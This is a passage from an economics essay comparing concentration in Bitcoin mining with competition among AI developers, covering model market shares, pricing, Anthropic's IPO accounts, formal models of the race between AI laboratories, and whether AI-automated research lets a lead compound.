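Mining is also concentrated by country. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026) puts the American share at 37.4%, Russia's at 16.9% and China's at 12%. This is consistent with miners going where power is cheap, although governments also matter, as when China banned mining in 2021.

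The four largest pools had about 74% of the world's mining power in early October 2026, according to Hashrate Index's *Top Bitcoin Mining Pools* (2026). Foundry had 26.6%, AntPool 21.0%, F2Pool 16.4% and ViaBTC 9.8%. Binance then announced it would close its pool in November. In *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*, Brooks (2026) expected the pool's miners to move to larger operators.

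Mining may be even more concentrated than this. In *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, the Bitcoin developer b10c (2025) found evidence that several smaller pools pass on AntPool's work under their own names. If these pools and AntPool are counted as one, six pools produced more than 95% of blocks. In May 2017, the six largest pools had less than 65% of the mining power.

Miners now also compete with AI companies for cheap power and buildings. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* reports that Core Scientific, a large miner, plans to leave mining by the end of 2026 and host AI companies' computers instead. If a miner could resell its electricity at a high price, using it to mine is expensive even under a cheap contract.

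Pools usually choose which payments go into a block, though they do not take their members' income. In 2021 the mining company Marathon announced a pool that would exclude payments involving addresses under American sanctions, but it dropped the policy two months later (In Bitcoin We Trust, *Five Pools Dominate Bitcoin Mining. Who Decides Whether Your Payment Gets Through?*). Members who object can move their machines to another pool.

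Control over the record, unlike rewards, is not proportional to mining power. A pool with more than half of the power can outpace everyone else combined, and so decide which blocks count for as long as it keeps its majority. A miner with 1% would still earn 1% of the rewards if that pool accepted its blocks, but would have no say over the record. b10c notes that a pool with only 40% of the power has about a 50% chance of outpacing all the others over six blocks.

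## The market for the leading AI model

AI developers spend heavily on computing power, as Bitcoin miners do, but no rule sets their revenue in proportion to it. They earn money only if customers choose their models. Several developers usually have a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time. The developer of the best model might earn most of the revenue, or the revenue might be split among several developers.

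No public figures divide the industry's revenue by model. The closest evidence comes from online marketplaces that sell access to many models, and from the accounts that the developer Anthropic published in October 2026 ahead of a planned stock market listing.

### Reasons to expect a superstar market

In Rosen's theory, superstars appear when buyers will pay more for slightly better quality and sellers can cheaply serve more buyers. Small differences in quality can matter a great deal when a task has many steps. Suppose a programming job takes 50 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes about 78% of jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61%. If a failed job costs $100 of an engineer's time, the better model saves about $17 a job on average, and its developer could charge up to that much more per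 job.

Reaching more buyers is also fairly cheap. A developer pays to train a model once, and each new customer then needs only computing time. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 cents for every dollar of revenue. Some of this probably paid for training. But if even half went on answering customers' requests, each dollar of sales cost about 27 cents to deliver, whereas another stream of a song costs almost nothing. A developer that runs short of chips must also turn customers away, which leaves room for its rivals.

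### Reasons to doubt it

Many tasks are less demanding than a 50-step programming job. If a company translates customer reviews and each mistake costs it 10 cents, a model that errs on 1% of reviews is worth only a tenth of a cent more per review than one that errs on 2%. If the better model costs a cent more per review to run, the company will choose the worse one.

Buyers also disagree about which model is better. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) studies votes on LMArena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and pick the one they prefer. Because the models are anonymous, fame cannot sway voters as it sways listeners in Adler's theory of stardom. Models with higher test scores generally did better, but a high score on coding tests made a model more likely to be picked for coding and mathematics requests and less likely to be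 picked for writing and casual conversation. Caoui estimates that greater capability accounted for 61% of the average user's gain from new models between 2024 and 2025, and qualities such as tone and formatting accounted for the rest. After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI brought back its older model GPT-4o because some users preferred its style.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) describes how developers' profits depend on whether buyers see large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind most chatbots, as interchangeable. If they do, competition will push prices down to the cost of running the models, and even the best developer will earn little. If buyers have different needs, several developers can charge more than that cost, including those whose models aren't the most capable.

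### How long a leader lasts

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through a single connection. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, and sellers charge by the million tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combined OpenRouter's public figures with records from business customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service.

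The leading models on OpenRouter changed rapidly in 2025. The ten most popular models in December had about 60% of all tokens, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the leading models at the start of the year and had almost no users by the end. Among developers, Anthropic reached 50% of tokens early in the year, Google passed 40% in the middle, and xAI took the lead later with a cheap coding model called Grok Code Fast 1.

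The share of tokens at each rank changed less than the developers who held it. The largest developer at any time had 25% to 50% of tokens, the second had 15% to 30%, and the sixth to tenth together had 5% to 15%. This resembles a golf tournament's prize schedule, where the prize for each place stays the same while the players who finish there change. Unlike golf prizes, though, these shares aren't set in advance, and they vary widely.

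Leads in capability have also become shorter. Demirer and colleagues tracked the highest score on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several exams. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held first place for about a year. From around April 2024, the lead passed between companies more often and the top score rose in smaller steps, except for a jump when OpenAI introduced models that reason before answering.

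The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, uses a different test. What it calls the AI Economic Frontier is made up of the best-performing model at each price, so a cheap model can be on the frontier without being among the most capable. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers reaching this frontier rose from two to eight over three years, and they typically stayed on it for only a few months. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models rose from 9 to 47. So most developers are not on the frontier, and those that reach it have to keep releasing better or cheaper models to stay there.

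On OpenRouter, use is more concentrated within each kind of task than across the whole site, so the eight frontier developers may not all compete for every customer. Demirer and colleagues calculated a Herfindahl index, the sum of squared shares, for each kind of task. It was between 0.3 and 0.5 for programming, health and marketing, as it would be with two or three equal sellers. For translation it was almost 0.8, about what it would be if one seller had 89% of the business and another had 11%.

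Translation is the closest to a winner-take-all market in the data, yet its users pay some of the lowest prices, about 17 cents per million input tokens, and choose models with the lowest average test scores. Programmers choose the most capable models but spread their use more widely. Willingness to pay for the best model therefore does not explain why the translation market is so concentrated.

### What better models can charge

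Prices have fallen steeply for any given level of quality. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. The OECD's price index, which adjusts for quality across the whole market, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The index fell less partly because it covers all models on sale, while the thousandfold figure covers only the cheapest model that meets an ageing standard.

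Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a shorter version of the study in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. In *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, asator quotes its three explanations for the fall: smaller models can now do the same work, chips and software run them more efficiently, and developers compete. The average price per token stayed about the same in 2025 because buyers moved to better models as these became affordable. In January, the median token came from a model that scored 30 out of 100 on the Intelligence Index. By the end of the year, it came from one that scored 44.

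Even so, about 90% of tokens in December 2025 came from models scoring 60 or less, when the top model scored above 70. If the other 10% cost six times as much per token, the higher-scoring models would collect 40% of the money, a large share but far from all of it.

Across 152 models, each extra point on the index went with a price about 4% higher, so a ten-point lead went with a price almost 50% higher. But scores alone explained a tenth of the differences in price, and two models with the same score could differ in price almost a hundredfold.

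Much of the gap depends on whether a model is open. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough chips can run it and sell access. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models cost 87% less than closed ones with the same score and similar features. In the simplest version of Rosen's model, an equally good seller at a lower price takes the market, but closed models still processed most of the tokens.

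Buyers may know something the tests miss, such as how reliably a model works with their software. They may also distrust open models, worry about privacy or value customer support. Prices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Three studies of OpenRouter disagree about how much business open models have.

| Study | Open models' share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | 25% in January 2025, 45% in August, 25% in December |
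| Aubakirova and colleagues | About 27% on average over a year, about a third by late 2025 |
| Nagle and Yue | 20% on average |

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens using OpenRouter's internal records. Some of its authors work for OpenRouter, which earns a fee on the use of every model it offers, and others work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the open share stayed below 30%, but later report 45% for August. A range of a fifth to a third is therefore safer than any single figure.

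Closed models lead in all three studies, and their lead is much larger in revenue than in tokens. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. If closed models handle 80% of tokens at six times the price, they collect 96% of the revenue. At 70% of tokens, they would still collect 93%.

No open model has a permanent lead. In late 2024, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had more than half of open-model tokens. A year later, Aubakirova and colleagues found that no single model had more than about 25%, and five to seven models shared most of the use. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went from nothing to substantial traffic in one quarter.

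### How buyers respond to a lower price

A market where small differences decide who wins should be very sensitive to price. In Adler's two-artist example, where copies are free to make, an artist could capture every customer by charging slightly less than the other.

Demirer and colleagues measured how sensitive buyers are to price using open models, which several companies often sell access to at different prices. They compared sellers of the same model on the same day to hold quality fixed. They estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, so a seller that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens but earns only about 1% more revenue.

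This is surprisingly little for what is nominally the same product, but the sellers differ in speed and reliability, and some buyers may not check prices every day. OpenRouter's software also chooses the seller for some requests, so the estimate partly measures its routing rules. The estimate describes short-run choices between sellers of one model, not how many customers a developer would gain over a year by offering a better model at the same price. The journal version's abstract does not list it among the findings.

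### What a new release does to rivals

When one laboratory wins a patent race, the others get no patent. Fradkin looked for a similar effect in the AI market by tracking daily use on OpenRouter around the releases of three models in early 2025. Fradkin's later paper with Demirer added more cases.

| Release | What happened to other models |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost as much use as the new model gained; rivals' use barely changed |
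| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google, February 2025) | No visible loss for any rival |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, spring 2025) | Growth of Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model levelled off |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (xAI, August 2025) | Rivals' use continued on its earlier trend |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024, on Azure) | The two most popular existing models lost customers at once |

Except on Azure, where most of the models came from OpenAI, new releases mainly replaced the same developer's older model or brought in new business. This is compatible with the rapid changes in market share, because a developer's share can fall even if it loses no customers. If a developer sells 30 of the 100 units in a market and a newcomer's sales add another 50, the developer's share drops from 30% to 20% while its sales stay the same.

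Fradkin's comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Gemini 2.5 Pro is especially hard to reconcile with payment by rank. Claude cost $3 per million input tokens and Gemini $1.25. On a test of programming in several languages, Claude without its extended reasoning mode solved 60.4% of problems, and Gemini solved 72.9%. Claude was still used more, including by programmers. Its greater use may reflect strengths that the test missed, a good fit with popular coding tools, or brand loyalty.

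These studies have no control group, because nobody randomly withheld a new model from some users. If a popular app joined OpenRouter in the same week as a release, the growth would appear to come from the new model. The studies also cover about 20 days on each side of a release, which is too short to show customers leaving gradually. Total demand was growing fast throughout, so the studies provide little evidence about what would happen once growth slows.

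Older versions can also stay in demand after newer ones appear. Demand for Claude 3.7 remained substantial after Claude 4 was released. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, found the same pattern among open models on AI Ping, a service that directs requests to the companies hosting them. Their explanation is that a firm has reasons to keep a model it has already tested and built software around.

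### Do firms use several suppliers?

On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their requests to one model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that firms were trying alternatives without depending on them. The figures count models rather than suppliers, so a firm using two OpenAI models is included in the share using more than one.

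More recent data come from Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), which draws on payments by more than 70,000 American businesses that use Ramp's cards and accounting software. Among firms that paid either Anthropic or OpenAI, 52% paid both. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July 2026 and passed OpenAI's for the first time.

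A firm that already has accounts with both companies can easily shift most of its spending to the smaller supplier if that supplier releases a better model, without signing a new contract. But using two suppliers also keeps the second-best developer in business, since it receives some money from customers who prefer its rival. The Ramp report counts customers and does not show how they divide their spending.

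### What the marketplaces leave out

OpenRouter is an unusual part of the market, and Nagle and Yue estimate that it accounts for just under 1% of all spending on running language models. Programming made up almost half of its recent tokens and role-playing about 15%, according to Demirer and colleagues. Its customers are disproportionately start-ups. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT directly and some large coding products, such as Cursor.

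These gaps probably make the market look more changeable than it is. OpenRouter makes switching easy, so it attracts buyers who want to switch. A bank that has spent six months checking one model for security and legal risks would be less likely to switch, and would probably buy directly from the developer. OpenAI was only briefly prominent on OpenRouter in 2025, which reflects where its customers buy more than how many it has.

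Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. Developers sometimes offer models for free, as xAI did with Grok Code Fast 1 in one popular coding app. A free model can account for a large share of tokens while bringing in very little revenue.

### What one leading developer earns

Company accounts avoid most of these problems, but few are available. Anthropic filed its prospectus with the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026. OpenAI had filed only confidentially, in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, so its accounts were not public. Google's models are part of a much larger company.

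The revenue and operating losses in the table come from Financial Express, and operating costs are the sum of the two. The full-year figures come from accounts that must be audited before a listing, while half-year figures are usually unaudited.

| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Revenue per dollar of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $0.6 billion | 7 cents |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.4 billion | 11 cents |
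| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.6 billion | 36 cents |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96 cents |

Anthropic's costs for 2025 include a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Its widely reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 is mostly an accounting entry. It had issued securities that convert into its shares, and they became more valuable as the company did.

Anthropic's growth was still accelerating in 2026. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion, more than twice the first quarter's and more than the company's total revenue up to the end of 2025. The company also made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, the first in the filing. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September. Existing customers spent about nine times as much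 as they had a year before.

Anthropic's share of the market can be estimated only roughly, because the market's total revenue is itself an estimate. In excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that AI companies took in $110 billion over twelve months and $175 billion a year at June 2026's rate. Anthropic's revenue was about 18% of the twelve-month total, and its second-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, was about 26% of the annual rate. Azhar's total is unaudited, and it counts some customers' money twice because it includes what AI developers pay cloud companies for training. Anthropic's share of what customers spent was therefore probably higher.

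Anthropic seems to have grown partly by taking a larger share of a growing market. Its models were at or near the frontier throughout, as were OpenAI's and Google's, so revenue can evidently move quickly between companies with similar capabilities. Anthropic's accounts alone cannot show how much of its gain came from better models and how much from spending on sales staff or computing capacity.

### What a developer below the frontier earns

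Demirer and colleagues found that several models from more than one company were near the top of the Intelligence Index in late 2025. Use was much more concentrated. Below the leading two or three developers, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese developer Qwen each had between 1% and 10% of tokens, and the dozens of developers outside the top ten shared a few percent. Revenue must be even more unequal, because most of these smaller developers publish open models, which sell for much less.

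Fradkin calculates that OpenRouter's customers spent about $200,000 a day in April 2025. A developer with 1% of that spending would have received at most $2,000 a day, or about $730,000 a year. If the rest of the market, about a hundred times as large, had split its spending the same way, the developer would have received about $73 million a year from it. Anthropic's operating costs in 2025 were over 170 times that. A developer with 1% of sales could pay for a specialised or inexpensive model, but not one that competes with Anthropic's.

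The developer of an open model may not receive even the 1%. Any company with enough chips can sell access to the model, and some of the most popular open models each have more than 20 sellers on OpenRouter. Customers then pay whichever company runs the model. Developers may have other reasons to publish open models, such as attracting customers to their own cloud services.

A developer can still do well with a model that is far from the most capable. Gemini 2.0 Flash was never a frontier model, but it was fast and cheap, and within weeks it was used more than any of the rivals Fradkin compared it with. The OECD counts such a model as on its frontier. But its developer, Google, could afford to develop several models at once and run them on its own computers.

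Payment by quality fits this evidence better, provided that quality means something different to each kind of buyer and that a low price can make up for lower capability. Payment by rank alone does not fit, because under a fixed prize schedule Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not have outsold a cheaper model that scored higher, and a model's income would not depend on how far ahead it was. Small differences in capability still go with large differences in revenue, as in Rosen's model, but buyers rank models on many scales, just as listeners prefer different genres.

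Payment by share is harder to test, because only Anthropic has published what it spends. Its revenue per dollar of costs rose from 7 cents to 96 cents in less than four years, so its income did not stay in fixed proportion to its spending. This doesn't prove that large spenders get more for each dollar, since the whole market was growing and research spending brings in revenue in later years. But a proportional return looks unlikely for the smallest developers, because they can't buy 1% of a frontier model. A developer with 1% of Anthropic's 2025 budget would have had about $126 million for everything, including staff and chips.

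Current revenue may also be only a small part of what the developers are competing for. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in October 2026, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. The lower figure is about 32 times its second-quarter revenue at an annual rate. Investors who pay that much expect sales to grow far beyond today's and Anthropic to keep a good part of them.

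## The race between AI laboratories and whether a lead lasts

The leader in the AI market has changed often, but that could stop once AI does most of the research on new AI. A laboratory with a better model could then improve its next model faster than its rivals, and the gap would widen without extra money or staff. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI companies expect such an early advantage to compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

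Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain why the advantage may come late. Under this rule, the tasks that people still do limit how fast the whole laboratory can work. Suppose AI does any research task ten times as fast as a person. A laboratory that gives AI half of its tasks works only 1.8 times as fast as before, one that gives it 90% works 5.3 times as fast, and one that gives it all of them works ten times as fast. If a laboratory automates all its tasks three months before its rivals, it does work in those months that would previously have taken 30 months, while a rival at 90% does about 16 months' worth.

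An AI laboratory's lead keeps growing only if three conditions hold. Better AI has to speed up research enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find. Rivals have to be slow to copy the leader's methods. They also have to be unable to buy access to the leader's AI, since it would give them the same help with their own research.

### A race that the most capable team always wins

Most formal models of the race descend from patent-race models and are used to study how much safety laboratories give up for speed. This requires assumptions about how much a lead helps and what the losers get.

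*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is an early model of this race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random from the same range, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of safety is the chance that the AI works as intended. If it does, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the teams mind losing to one another. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets 0.

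Suppose that everyone can see the teams' capabilities, the best team leads the second by 0.3, and e is 0.5. The best team chooses a safety level of 0.6. To beat it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it an average payoff of just under 0.3. If it gives up, it gets half the value of a safe AI, which arrives 60% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.3. It therefore has no reason to compete, and the best team wins with an average payoff of 0.6.

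The leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 0.5 and the lead is only 0.1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. The most capable team still always wins, as in a contest that goes to the highest bidder. With more teams, the best two tend to be closer in capability, so the risk rises. If e is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, a race between two teams ends in disaster 67% of the time and a race between five teams 83% of the time.

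Armstrong and colleagues end their model when the first AI appears, so it cannot show whether a lead would last. The model also leaves out resources. Each of five teams has a 20% chance of drawing the highest capability, and no team can improve its chance by spending more.

### What a head start is worth

Chance plays a larger part in Gan's model. Each laboratory has a date when it reaches an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories' chances of winning a commercial prize then follow the difference form, with dates in place of effort and a sensitivity, κ, in place of k. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against any one rival by e^κ. With κ at 0.075, Gan's main value, a month multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a year by about 2.5. A laboratory that is a year ahead of two rivals with the same date therefore has a 2.5/4.5, or about 55%, chance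 of winning, and each rival has about 22%.

The table shows the leader's chance against two level rivals.

| Sensitivity per month | Six months ahead | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0375 | 39% | 44% | 55% |
| 0.075 | 44% | 55% | 75% |
| 0.15 | 55% | 75% | 95% |

Gan derived the value of 0.075 by assuming that three competing laboratories would choose to spend half of their computing power on research. In the model, faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that destroys every laboratory. At the assumed speed, slowing down would reduce that risk by about 8.3% for each month of delay, so the laboratories must have a strong reason to hurry. Impatience and each laboratory's disregard for two-thirds of the risk it creates explain 0.75% a month. Gan attributes the other 7.5% to the contest.

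The fitted sensitivity also depends on how much the winner gets. Gan assumes that every laboratory keeps some value, B, and that the winner gets a further 3B, so with three laboratories the prize is half of everything at stake. The same racing speed would imply a sensitivity of 0.15 if the prize were a quarter of the total, and just under 0.04 if it were nearly all of it. All three rows of the table fit the same assumed speed, with different guesses about what the losers keep.

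The speed of the race is very sensitive to κ. With the prize held at half of the total, halving κ cuts the share of computing power that goes to research from 50% to 8%, while doubling κ raises it to 95%, the model's maximum.

Gan's equations also give a rough idea of a small laboratory's chances. Research speed in the model rises with the square root of computing power, so a laboratory with 1% of the computing power works at about a tenth of the speed of a single rival with 99%, when both have equally good AI. If the large laboratory finishes in 18 months, the small one finishes in about 51 rather than 180, because its computing power keeps growing. At a sensitivity of 0.075, finishing 33 months late gives it about an 8% chance of the prize, which is eight times its share of computing power. At a sensitivity of 0.15, its chance is about 0.7%.

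The 8% is hard to believe. Gan fitted the sensitivity to the value of arriving slightly earlier, so the estimate may not hold for a delay of almost three years. The calculation also assumes that the prize can still be won when the small laboratory arrives.

### What second place pays

In a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, nobody wins or loses outright. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profit is

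profit = e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. A firm earns more as it improves and less as its rival improves. If both improve equally, both earn more. Each firm's share of their combined profits depends only on the gap between them, and follows the difference form with α + β in place of k. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, a follower that is one unit behind earns 18% of the combined profits, and one that is two units behind earns 5%. The follower always earns something.

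The two firms have the same top speed, and better AI does not speed up research, so the gap between them never changes if both race at full speed. But the leader may not want to, because running too far ahead of safety research risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is high enough, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the follower always races, while the leader advances to a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. A leader can therefore choose to give up its lead. This equilibrium is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, because a firm could build a larger lead before its rival responded.

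The same economists published an earlier model in July, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In that model, a firm that stops developing keeps earning from its existing technology, but earns less as its rival moves ahead.

In other models, the prize comes at the end. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries compete, and the better-placed one is more likely to win. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is from 0 to 1. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies each choose in every round between a safe step of length 1 and a risky step of length 1.5. The game lasts nine rounds on average, and the company that is further along at the end takes the whole final prize, even if it is only half a step ahead. The other keeps what it earned in each round, unless its own risky steps cause a setback that wipes out everything.

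| Model | How the race is decided | What a loser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Highest capability minus safety | Anything from nothing to the winner's full payoff, depending on e |
| Gan | By chance, with better odds for earlier arrival | A quarter of the winner's payoff |
| Fudenberg and Koh, September model | No single winner | A profit that shrinks as the gap grows |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | By chance, with better odds for the leader | Anything from nothing to the winner's full payoff, depending on W |
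| *Humans Are More Diverse* | Most progress at the end | Its earnings along the way |

All of these payoffs are assumptions. Gan's quarter corresponds to an enmity of 0.75 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and neither paper gives evidence that 0.75 is a better guess than 0.2 or 1. Today's market is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's version, since companies behind the leader still have paying customers. That would change if a leader could use its AI to shut its rivals down, for example by military means.

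### How quickly a follower can copy

None of these race models includes imitation. Gan adds it in a companion paper about rival countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). A follower there advances through its own research and by copying, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month. If the leader moves at a steady speed, and faster than the follower's own research, the gap settles at

gap = (leader's speed − follower's own research speed) / fraction copied each month

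Suppose the leader advances 10 units a month, the follower's own research adds 2, and copying closes 10% of the gap each month. The gap settles at 80 units, or eight months of the leader's progress. At that point the follower copies 8 units a month and discovers 2, which matches the leader's 10.

If the leader automates its research and doubles its speed, the gap settles at 180 units, more than twice its previous size. The leader now covers that distance in nine months, so the follower is only one month further behind than before. At this rate of copying, no steady speed would put the leader more than ten months ahead. A faster leader would gain little in Gan's contest, which depends on dates, but a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where profits depend on the gap in capability.

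Slower copying does more to make a lead last. If the follower closed only 2% of the gap each month, the original gap would settle at 400 units, or 40 months. If it could copy nothing, the gap would grow by 8 units each month without limit. Automation might slow copying, because a laboratory whose AI agents do the research has fewer staff who understand its methods well enough to take them to a rival.

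Copying also becomes less useful as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. If the leader in the first example stopped completely, the follower would close half of the gap in about five months but would need another eleven to close the rest. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

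In that scenario, the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace when both have equally good AI. By the square-root rule, that pace requires less than 2% of the leader's research computing power, so a small laboratory could apparently stay six months behind the frontier with very little computing power. But Gan assumes that copying takes no resources. A real laboratory that learns a rival's method still needs enough chips to train a model with it.

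The six-month lag and the twelve-month catch-up time are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the lag at four to eight months. The market offers better evidence that well-funded companies catch up quickly, since rivals did so after OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Those rivals had computing power on a similar scale to OpenAI's, so their success shows little about whether smaller companies could catch up.

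Open models cost almost nothing to copy, so a laboratory with the chips to run them need not be further behind the leading closed models than the best open models are. The price of matching GPT-4 fell a thousandfold in two years, which suggests that capabilities once limited to the frontier do not stay exclusive for long. But the fall in price does not show exactly how far open models trail closed ones, and a few months could matter a great deal if research were running at ten times its present speed.

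### Renting the leader's AI

A rival that can rent the leader's model may not need to copy the leader. Suppose the leader's models improve by one point a month on some scale, and each point makes research 10% more productive. If the leader sells each model as soon as it is ready, rivals can use it in their research too, so the leader gets no advantage from using it. If the leader holds each model back for three months, its researchers always have a model three points better than the one rivals can rent, which makes them about a third more productive.

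Holding models back costs the leader revenue. Even so, Pistillo and colleagues report that companies now publicly acknowledge that their most capable AI is the one they use internally. Some delay before release therefore already exists, though its length is not clear from this.

Gan considers the opposite extreme, in which every laboratory publishes all its findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, so the race ends. The laboratories also slow down, because each one's research now raises the risk that all of them face. In practice, laboratories release their findings late and keep some research private, and each month of delay restores part of the head start.

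### How much research AI already does

The laboratories publish their own figures on how far they have automated research, and Pistillo and colleagues collected the latest in November 2026. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. It also "led" 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of work by AI agents for every day of work by a person. People still chose the direction of research and made the most important decisions.

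These figures mostly measure inputs. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that such evidence comes largely from laboratory researchers, who have incentives to emphasise AI's contribution. It adds that faster inputs need not mean faster results, since laboratories may need more automation just to maintain the present pace. For similar reasons, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on AI-assisted research mixed. Researchers work towards vague goals and can take a long time to learn whether a change improved a model.

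Pistillo and colleagues cite one estimate that is closer to a measure of output. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI used inside the company probably contributed. The estimate covers only Anthropic, and if its rivals sped up by the same amount, no company's lead, measured in months, grew any faster.

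Progress has also sped up more widely. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024. The acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. New training methods can explain it without AI systems contributing to the research, so it is weak evidence for the feedback loop.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

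In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to work out how strong the feedback has to be for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

Their calculation traces one round of the loop, starting with a laboratory that increases its research effort by 15%. Research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 15% more effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient. The laboratory can then train a model as if it had 15% more computing power, which has been worth about one point on the index. The loop repeats at full strength if that one-point improvement raises research effort by another 15%, and weakens with each round if it raises effort by less.

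Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded.

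Even feedback too weak to sustain itself makes a lead larger. At 9% a point, the first extra point leads to about 0.6 of a point in the next round, then 0.35, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points. The table applies the same arithmetic to other values. It assumes the leader has one identical rival, which can neither copy nor rent the leader's AI.

| Gain in research effort per index point | What a one-point lead grows to |
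|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 points |
| 9% | 2.4 points |
| 12% | 4.5 points |
| 14% | 11 points |
| 15.4% or more | No limit |

A laboratory close to the threshold would therefore gain a very large lead from a small one without ever crossing it.

The 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and if the true gain were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4%. But 9% is an average over 16 points, and they believe recent points have been worth more than earlier ones.

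The threshold is also uncertain. One cited estimate is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three times. If research effort only tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. But research effort may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort and efficiency both grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to about 15%. The available data are not enough to show whether the leading laboratories are above or below the threshold.

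### Bottlenecks and the price of staying close

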